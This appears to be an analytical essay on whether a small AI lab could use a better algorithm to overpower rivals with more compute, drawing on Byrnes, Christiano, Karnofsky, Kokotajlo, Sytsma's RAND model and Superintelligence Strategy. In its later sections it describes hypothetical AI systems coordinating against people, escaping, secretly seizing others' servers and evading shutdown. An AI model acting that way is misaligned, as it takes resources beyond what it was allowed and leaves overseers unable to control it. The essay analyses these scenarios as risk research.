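Paul Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it ever doubles in one year. If a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, a weaker version should appear first and earn money, which would attract the large labs. Before the AI reached human level, developers could make up for its weaknesses with advantages such as extra speed, larger size and many copies. On this view, a small group would face well-funded competitors long before it had a decisive advantage.

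Byrnes thinks the weaker version would be hard to notice. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more. He therefore expects the new AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research after its first impressive results. He challenges people who expect gradual progress to name a bottleneck that would let a system become impressive but then hold it at that level for years.

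AlphaZero supports only part of this. It passed human level quickly, but Cannell points out that it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. Go is also simple enough for a small network to predict perfectly how each move will change the board, whereas a small network couldn't perfectly predict the effects of decisions in running a company.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes supports his own position with a view he associates with Christiano, that machine-learning researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a given method allows. If so, a new method would also become efficient soon after its discovery. One of his examples is nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold drop in seven years. He attributes roughly 6-fold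 of this to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold to tuning the software for its hardware. A brain-like system wouldn't depend on a large body of text, so it would gain less from years of work on data. Its training runs would also be small, so new ideas would be quick to test.

Byrnes's accounting leaves out some large gains. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that gains from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, should count as efficiency gains, because they let a small model do what once took a much larger one. If they do count, language models have become much more efficient since the transformer, and a brain-like AI might need years of similar work. Byrnes doesn't consider the analogy between the two kinds of AI strong evidence either way.

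### Who would find it

Researchers have looked for alternatives to the transformer. One of Byrnes's readers lists RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based, which have all matched it without clearly beating it. The reader infers that these architectures share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replies that the bottleneck could come from the general approach they have in common, in which case the list is weak evidence about how a different approach would perform.

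Cannell makes a broader version of the objection. Evolution explored designs for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly arrived at similar ones, which AI researchers have since rediscovered. He therefore thinks a sudden jump to a design many orders of magnitude better is unlikely. Byrnes concedes that people rarely make hugely profitable breakthroughs that others could have made years earlier, but notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, had remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize, and its proof might still turn out to be short. These examples show that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't show that a simple idea for far more efficient AI exists.

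A small group's chances also depend on how many experiments it takes to find the algorithm. With all the compute it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have done 3 × 10^23 operations, one human lifetime's worth, in about seven minutes. In a year it could have done over 70,000 lifetimes' worth, while a group with 1,000 H100s could do about 40. If finding the algorithm takes thousands of trials of that size, the large lab will almost certainly find it first.

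Byrnes thinks the obstacle is a missing idea, and that researchers will find it by playing with toy models. This assumes that compute contributes very little to research progress. The history of the transformer makes that doubtful, since its advantage grew with scale and a toy experiment would have understated it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports the same about the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3. But Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to reach human level on very little compute, so a toy experiment with one might be close to full size.

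The large labs could also join the search. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten expect them to pursue new approaches seriously if scaling stalls, with far more researchers than any small group has. They could use language models in the search too, and the labs with the most inference compute could run the most of them. Byrnes expected in 2025 that language models would remain research tools, comparable to a search engine. OpenAI's agents were doing more than that by August 2026, though people still chose the research directions.

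### What a compute advantage would still be worth

Suppose Byrnes is right and a small group gets there first, with a method 1,000 times as efficient as anyone else's but only a hundredth of the leading lab's compute. The group would then have ten times as much effective compute as that lab. By the lag formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, it would be about ten months ahead. Once the large lab had the method too, the small group would be about 20 months behind.

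Rivals could probably copy the system quickly, because the simple algorithm and cheap, weeks-long training run that let a small group build it would help them just as much. Hanson's point about leaks applies strongly here, since Byrnes expects the key researchers to publish their toy models and code. A group that wanted to keep its lead would have to stop publishing before its work looked important to anyone else.

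The large lab could then run more copies and train a bigger, presumably smarter version. If each copy needed a single H100, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would support 1.74 million copies, compared with 1,000 for a group with 1,000 chips. Byrnes accepts that larger systems would be more capable, but he argues that a careless group's AI could still start a pandemic and that large actors might fail to defend against it. This is a good argument that a small group's AI could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the group could overpower its rivals.

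His better reply is that the first system might not leave its rivals time to copy it. He borrows the term "free energy" for unexploited opportunities, such as poorly secured chips and people who are easy to manipulate. A far superhuman AI would find many of these at once, and every chip it stole would help it get more. The group would then need hardly any compute to reach the critical ability, but it would still have to acquire a lot to keep its lead.

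Restrictions on chips would do little to stop such a group, since governments can't monitor every set of ten H100s.

### Evidence to look for

The best evidence for Byrnes's view would be a system that learned language or a new trade on a few dozen chips, from about as much experience as a person gets. An earlier sign would be a method that beat transformers by a wide margin at equal compute in small experiments and kept its lead in larger ones. Either result would be stronger evidence if it came from a small lab.

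A language model that founded and ran a large company unaided would refute his claim that they can't, and would make it less likely that a new algorithm reaches that level of ability first. His view would also be weaker if researchers worked out the cortex's algorithm and found that it needed a data centre, or if a brain-like system became commercially useful and then improved slowly for a decade.

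The lack of a breakthrough so far is harder to interpret. Cannell treats every year of smooth progress as evidence against a sudden jump. But Byrnes expects the new approach to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds, so he would also predict a few years of smooth progress. In 2025 he estimated that the breakthrough was 5 to 25 years away, so its absence would be only weak evidence against his view in 2030 but strong evidence by 2050.

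## Whether a leader with little compute could overpower rivals with more

A lab with better algorithms or better research taste could be the first to build a human-level AI system without having the most chips, but its chips would limit how many copies it could run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI to turn capital into labour, so that a country's power will depend on both the ability of its AI systems and the number of chips that run them. A leader with little compute would have better systems than its rivals but could run fewer copies.

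### How many workers the chips could run

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimates the size of an AI workforce. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. If its developer then spent the same amount of compute on running copies, it would get

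10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work.

That is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for one year. That many copies would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

The number is so large because the example assumes that training takes 10^30 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per H100, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would need about five years to do that many. Karnofsky's developer therefore has far more compute than the whole world had then. The table instead divides up those 16 million H100-equivalents. It uses both Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each AI and one ten times as high, which was the central estimate in his source report. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast also implies the higher figure, since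 it allows about two and a half H100s for each automated researcher.

| Share of 16 million | H100-equivalents | Copies at 10^14 operations a second | Copies at 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 64,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 640,000 |
| 50% | 8 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

The same shares of Karnofsky's 10^30 operations would support about 3 million, 30 million and 150 million copies for a year.

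An AI system can work 168 hours a week to a person's 40, so 64,000 copies would work as many hours as about 270,000 full-time staff. An actor with 1 percent of the world's compute would therefore have a workforce between the size of a large technology company and that of the American armed forces. That is a formidable staff for one lab, but a tiny fraction of the world's 5 billion working-age people.

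The leader's advantage also shrinks once rivals have a similar system. Suppose the leader has 1 percent of the world's compute and a rival with 50 percent is six months behind. Once the rival has a similar system, it can do as much work in about four days as the leader did in those six months. If the leader has 10 percent, the rival needs about five weeks. Because rivals can catch up on ordinary work this quickly, a leader with little compute has to use its head start to do something they can't quickly match or undo.

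Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable objection when many companies and governments have AI. He answers that AI systems might coordinate with one another against people, in which case only their combined numbers would matter. This argument doesn't help a lab dominate other labs, because the other labs' systems would have to change sides. It applies better to an AI system acting on its own. If its copies or allies ran in every large data centre, they could jointly control most of the world's compute even though each company had only a minority.

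### Jobs for millions and jobs for a few

Mass surveillance would require running many copies of a model. Suppose a government wanted AI to read 10,000 tokens of messages a day from each of a billion people. At the 85 cents per million tokens that Opus 4.6 cost in AISI's tests, this would cost $8.5 million a day. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 177,000 H100s running around the clock, which is slightly more than the 1 percent actor has and about a ninth of what the 10 percent actor has. A cheaper model could do some of the reading, but processing video would take much more compute.

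Running an industrial economy probably takes even more compute, since the AI would have to make decisions all day at every factory, mine and port. It also takes machines and materials, which extra copies of the AI can't replace. Similarly, thousands of copies could research different weapons at once, but someone would still have to build and test the designs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a view, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Because robotics has progressed slowly, a leader might be unable to manufacture those weapons quickly even if its AI could design them.

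Other jobs need few copies, because a good war plan, a flaw in a widely used program or an argument that wins over a minister is equally useful however many copies worked on it. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. Running that many copies would take fewer than 2,000 H100s, even at the table's higher figure for compute per copy. The actor with 1 percent of compute could run 90 groups of that size at once.

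But many of these jobs are valuable only to an actor with other assets. An AI system that chose nuclear targets much better than any general might run on a few chips, but it would be useless to anyone without a large arsenal. A state with little compute could therefore gain much more from a narrow lead than a company with the same number of chips. The company would have to take over such assets or persuade their owners to cooperate.

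### More than any rival, or more than all of them

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could come to dominate even if AI progress was gradual. He was answering the view, often associated with Paul Christiano, that AI progress will spread across many projects, as industrial technology did. The front-runner would then always face rivals that are only slightly weaker, and coalitions of them would keep it in check.

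Kokotajlo argued by analogy with the Industrial Revolution. He thought a country with a 30-year lead in technology could have dominated the others then. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo suggested that if progress depended mainly on compute, the project with the most would pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. Christiano replied that having more compute than all the others combined would take a large fraction of the world's spending, and that it would then make more sense to talk about a coalition of states than a project. Kokotajlo had meant more compute than any single rival, which a project can have with a small share of the world's total.

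Christiano thought this version implied a gigantic market failure. If economies of scale are so strong that a project with a small share of the world's compute can dominate because it is the largest, combining projects would be enormously valuable. Someone who expects such a project to win has to explain why investors haven't already combined projects. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether his own argument assumed such a failure.

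Compute might stay divided because competition law makes it hard for the largest companies to merge, and because investors may doubt that any government would let a lab keep the proceeds of world domination. Still, Christiano's objection is good against a leader whose advantage is scale, because others can see that advantage and pay for more of it. It's weaker against a lab with a secret method, since investors can't fund a discovery they don't know about.

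Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed about whether the rest of the world could hold the leader back. Kokotajlo thought a single company could keep its discoveries secret with some effort, but he expected a broad coalition to leak, so the leader could use everyone's discoveries as well as its own. He added that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could usually unite against the strongest but rarely do. Christiano expected the coalition to look much like the existing economy, with companies selling one another the use of their technology. He thought a project that refused to sell would earn less, buy less compute and fall behind.

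Kokotajlo pointed out that labs with rich owners can lose money for years, as DeepMind had. Others in the discussion noted that this gets harder when the whole economy is growing very fast, because a backer who could afford the leading project one year might be far too poor the next. Kokotajlo found this persuasive. The leader could get around this problem by selling answers without revealing how it produced them, as Google does with search, or by having a government fund it with taxes on everyone else's growth.

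In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew his central argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 300 ideas that nobody else knows, and a rival finds 100 new ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If the rival starts finding 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months, and the project would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

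A project that made all of its own discoveries would speed up along with everyone else and keep its lead, measured in time. But if 90 percent of its new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration helps its rivals just as much. Keeping a three-year lead through this acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The mistake matters less if dominance depends on the gap in ideas instead of the gap in time. The leader in the example still knows 300 things its rival doesn't, and that might be enough to win a war even if the rival will know them in four months. A reader raised this possibility, and Kokotajlo thought it might be right. Nobody has tested it against historical data. The leader would also have very little time to turn the ideas into weapons.

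Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Thirty percent is a minority share, but this is a guess that isn't based on a model, and a share of research isn't a share of compute. The leading lab has only about an eighth of the world's compute, so to do 30 percent of the research it would have to get at least twice as much research out of each chip as everyone else.

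By the end, the two disagreed less. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced AI and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than one that went to war with the United States. The company's own AI systems would probably have taken it over first. Small groups often gain control of large organisations. But such a company would win by gaining control of a state with most of the world's compute, which is consistent with Christiano's argument.

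### Conquest with a few hundred men

Kokotajlo has also used history to argue that a small force can take over a much larger society. His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Between 1510 and 1515, Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with at most a few thousand men at a time. Much of the ocean's trade passed through these ports. Kokotajlo argues that a modest lead in technology was enough when the invaders also had better experience and strategy.

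Disease and local allies are the main alternative explanations for the Spanish victories. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of the Aztec capital during the war, and the Inca empire had just been through a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Tens of thousands of soldiers from the Aztecs' enemies fought alongside Cortés, so he did not win with 500 men alone. Albuquerque is better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, because his opponents had cannon and had lived with the same diseases for centuries. But he took ports and fortresses and left the large inland states alone. The examples were also chosen from successes, and other expeditions of the same period ended in disaster.

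Cortés's reliance on allies makes the analogy more relevant to compute. He began with few soldiers and gained an army by exploiting divisions among people who had far more soldiers than he did. An AI leader might similarly set rival governments or companies against one another and gain the use of their chips. It would then have a large share of compute by the time of the decisive fight, despite starting with a small one.

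The analogy between the Conquistadors and an AI leader is weakest on time. The Aztecs couldn't build ocean-going ships or breed warhorses within two years, whereas followers in AI have recently matched the leader's earlier models in four to nine months. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the Conquistadors to a country that alone has superintelligence, which is a fairer comparison than to a lab half a year ahead. Rival governments today also know that superintelligence may be coming, and many are already spending heavily on it.

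### When an economic lead lasts

A leader that couldn't win quickly might still come to dominate through ordinary growth, by using its technology to earn more and its income to buy more hardware. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this process with two competing economies, one of which starts with a temporary lead in AI. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its strengths reinforce one another so much that the gap keeps widening whatever the follower can realistically do. Sytsma doesn't claim that such a leader could conquer or coerce anyone.

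The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, and a gap of 2.3 means the leader has ten times as much. The letter x stands for the gap in the quality of technology, z for how widely each economy uses AI, h for hardware and y for income. Once the head start has faded, the first three gaps change each year by these amounts:

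change in x = λ_x·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = λ_z·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = λ_h·h + μ·y

Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. If λ_x is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years as ideas spread. If λ_x is positive, better AI helps its owner improve AI quickly enough to widen the gap. The other terms connect the gaps. An economy that uses AI widely learns how to improve it (β), better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and income pays for hardware (μ). τ reduces the leader's advantage in use when it exceeds the leader's advantage in hardware. Income depends on technology, use and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, which can adjust quickly or slowly.

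With plenty of hardware, a lead lasts if λ_x is positive. It can also last when every λ is negative, provided that

βρ > λ_x·λ_z.

In other words, the cycle of wider use and better technology has to be stronger than the forces that close the gaps. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, hardware investment takes over part of this cycle, and the condition becomes

βμ > λ_x·(λ_h + μ).

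In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9, μ is 0.1, and every λ is −0.2, which means each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing sustained it. The left side is larger than the right in both conditions (0.81 against 0.04 in the first, 0.09 against 0.02 in the second), so the lead grows whether or not hardware is short.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameter values. In about a fifth, the leader and follower returned to equality. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of these extreme cases had a positive λ_x, which means that AI improved itself fast enough to widen the gap. These results depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are better evidence of how dominance could arise than of how likely it is. For example, Sytsma chose values of λ_x between −0.3 and 0.5, which made it positive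 in more than 60 percent of the simulations.

None of the simulations starts the leader with less hardware than the follower. The equations do show what would happen, however. In Sytsma's example of an intelligence explosion, λ_x and β are 0.1, λ_h is −0.1 and μ is 0.15. If hardware limits how much AI the leader can use, and capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is x + h. The equations for technology and hardware then simplify to

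change in x = 0.1x + 0.1h

change in h = 0.15x + 0.05h.

If a leader has a tenth of the follower's hardware, its technological lead shrinks at first unless its technology is more than ten times as good, because the follower learns more by using AI more widely. But the leader may also be closing the hardware gap in the meantime. The long-run winner depends on x + ⅔h, where x and h are the natural logarithms of the leader's technology and hardware relative to the follower's. This sum grows by about 20 percent a year in whichever direction it starts, so the leader eventually wins if the sum starts above zero. The leader therefore needs technology about 4.6 times as good as the follower's if it has a tenth of the hardware, or about 22 times as good if it has a hundredth.

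Winning this way would also be slow. Even with technology ten times as good, the leader, starting with a tenth of the follower's hardware, would take about seven years to match it. The extreme cases that Sytsma attributes to an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap in income. The numbers depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that a leader with less hardware could still become economically dominant if its technological lead were much larger than any leading lab has had over its closest rivals and lasted for years.

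The follower could also resist. Sytsma simulated a package of measures that restricted the leader's chips and supply chains and slowed its research, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The medium-strength version prevented the 100-fold gap in 68 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of cases with one. Earlier action generally worked better, and rivals that already controlled most of the chips could act against a small leader long before it had five times their income.

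### Defending with a slightly weaker system

Rivals don't need to match the leader's AI to avoid defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. An actor at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. If so, the leader has to get many levels ahead, not just reach a particular level first, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think getting that far ahead will be hard.

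Extra chips help the follower here, as they do in defending networks, because they let it use its slightly weaker system on a larger scale. A leader with little compute would do better where the defender's larger scale helps little, such as in an attack with a weapon that nobody on the other side understands.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states should not race towards human-level AI, partly because it is doubtful that the winner would dominate. They also argue that racing increases the risk of disaster, including humans losing control of the AI. An intelligence explosion might give the leader a large lead in ability but also make it lose control of the system behind that lead. In that case, no government or company would have a decisive advantage.

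### Nuclear weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its opponents in most conflicts without threatening their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure might achieve this. A strategic monopoly would also remove the ability to retaliate, and only that would count as a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

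Their examples of how AI might bring about a strategic monopoly include finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, and intercepting missiles in flight. Much of the difficulty lies outside computing. Finding submarines would probably take sensors across whole oceans, and missile defence takes large numbers of interceptors. A leader with few chips might invent either system first, but building it would still require an industrial base and would give rivals time to notice.

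The attack would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose an attacker had a 99 percent chance of disabling each of a rival's 300 warheads, and the outcomes were independent. On average, three warheads would survive, and the attacker would have only a 5 percent chance of disabling all of them. Exploiting a flaw shared by every warhead would improve those odds, but the attacker couldn't be sure the exploit worked without trying it.

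A leader might try to get around deterrence without destroying a rival's weapons, either by convincing the rival's government to give in or by growing so rich that the weapons no longer gave the rival much influence. Both would probably take longer than a lead of a few months.

### Sabotage works in both directions

A rival that feared losing could attack the leader's AI before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already deters any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. If that failed, they might use missiles, and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI.

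Large data centres are hard to protect. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Staff could still sabotage an underground data centre, and rivals could attack it during construction.

If a leader with few chips keeps them all at one site, a single successful attack could stop its work, whereas a rival with 20 equal sites could lose one and keep 95 percent of its compute. However, a small project is easier to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot a national superintelligence project in the desert, but a few thousand chips in an ordinary commercial data centre would look like any other customer's.

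Sabotage is also less effective against an advantage in algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that attacks on data centres could stop AI progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the need for large clusters. A leader that lost its machines would still know its methods and could start again on rented machines. The attack might delay it by a few months, though that could be its entire lead.

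The leader could also use sabotage to reduce its rivals' advantage in chips, but it would have to do an enormous amount of damage. An actor with 10 percent of the world's compute would have to disable eight ninths of everyone else's to hold half of what was left. An actor with 1 percent would have to disable 98 of every 99 chips held by others. Disrupting one rival's training run for a few weeks is much more realistic, and might help a good deal in a close race. Destroying most of the world's data centres would be an attack on every major power at once, including some with nuclear weapons.

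It is uncertain how far states would go to stop a leader. Missile strikes on a commercial data centre could start a war, so a government might hesitate until it was sure of the danger, and by then the leader might have finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that a leading project could use its AI to find and fix its own weaknesses. Deterrence is more convincing against a large government programme that takes years to build than against a lab whose rivals learn of its breakthrough only after it happens.

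### Stealing the model

Theft may be the worst threat to a leader with little compute, because a thief who copies a model's parameters doesn't have to train one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would protect a company against a well-resourced state's top-priority operations. They put AI companies at level two or three and don't expect them to reach level four or five within a few months.

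A thief with five times the leader's compute could run five times as many copies of the stolen model. The lag between them would shrink from the months it takes to train a model to the time the thief needed to set up the software. The leader would lose its advantage in ability and still have fewer chips. Any leader with little compute that planned to wait and build up its strength would therefore have to protect its model from every capable intelligence service throughout.

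A rival that steals the leader's model still needs people who can run and improve it. The leader might also use its unpublished methods to build a better model before the rival learns how. These methods protect the leader only if it keeps making discoveries rather than depending on a single breakthrough.

### Gaining compute after the lead

A leader with too few chips to win could try to use its better AI to get more. In that case, a dominant share of compute would be a result of its advantage instead of a condition for it. In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects human-level AI systems to earn money, which they or their owners could spend on renting hardware to run more copies. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with plenty of chips and few advanced AI systems as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could use rented machines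 to run a large number of copies of itself.

Buying a majority of compute would be expensive but not absurdly so. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 8 million H100-equivalents, half of what was running at the end of 2025, would cost about $140 billion a year. But the price would rise sharply as the leader bought up the supply, and long contracts already cover many of the chips. Time is probably the tighter limit. If the leader could double its share every three months, going from 10 percent to half would take about seven months, and going from 1 percent to half would take about 17. Most of rivals' recent lags behind the leader have been shorter than that, especially among the leading American labs.

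Small purchases would be easy to miss. Karnofsky points out that an AI system renting servers through human allies could look like a group of people running a trading business. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China has a wide range, which suggests that even a few percent of the world's stock can change hands without outsiders knowing exactly how much. Buying a majority would be hard to hide. If each of 8 million chips used about 700 watts, as an H100 does, they would draw nearly 6 gigawatts before cooling. Chipmakers, cloud providers and power companies would notice one buyer taking that much compute, and so would the customers who could no longer get any.

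Seizing compute could be quicker. Karnofsky suggests that an AI system that had broken into a company's servers might use them for its own purposes while appearing to do its normal work. It could probably hide for longer if it took a little from many owners. But the more it took, the less work those owners would get from their machines, and they could still cut the power once they found out. A system that took most of the world's compute this way would need to be safe from shutdown by the time anyone discovered it.

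A government could also give the leader the compute. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an American proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI, which would use emergency powers over industry to direct chips to a single programme. Since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, a lab that ran such a programme could gain a majority of it without building any data centres. The lab would need to persuade a government, and its best argument might be a convincing lead in AI.

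This route would be the most visible, since it would involve laws, contracts and the country's largest companies. It might still go ahead, because it would be legal and much of the public might support it. Courts, legislators and competing companies could object, but officials would be warning at the same time that a foreign rival was close behind. Other governments would also see the programme, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage it before it could finish.
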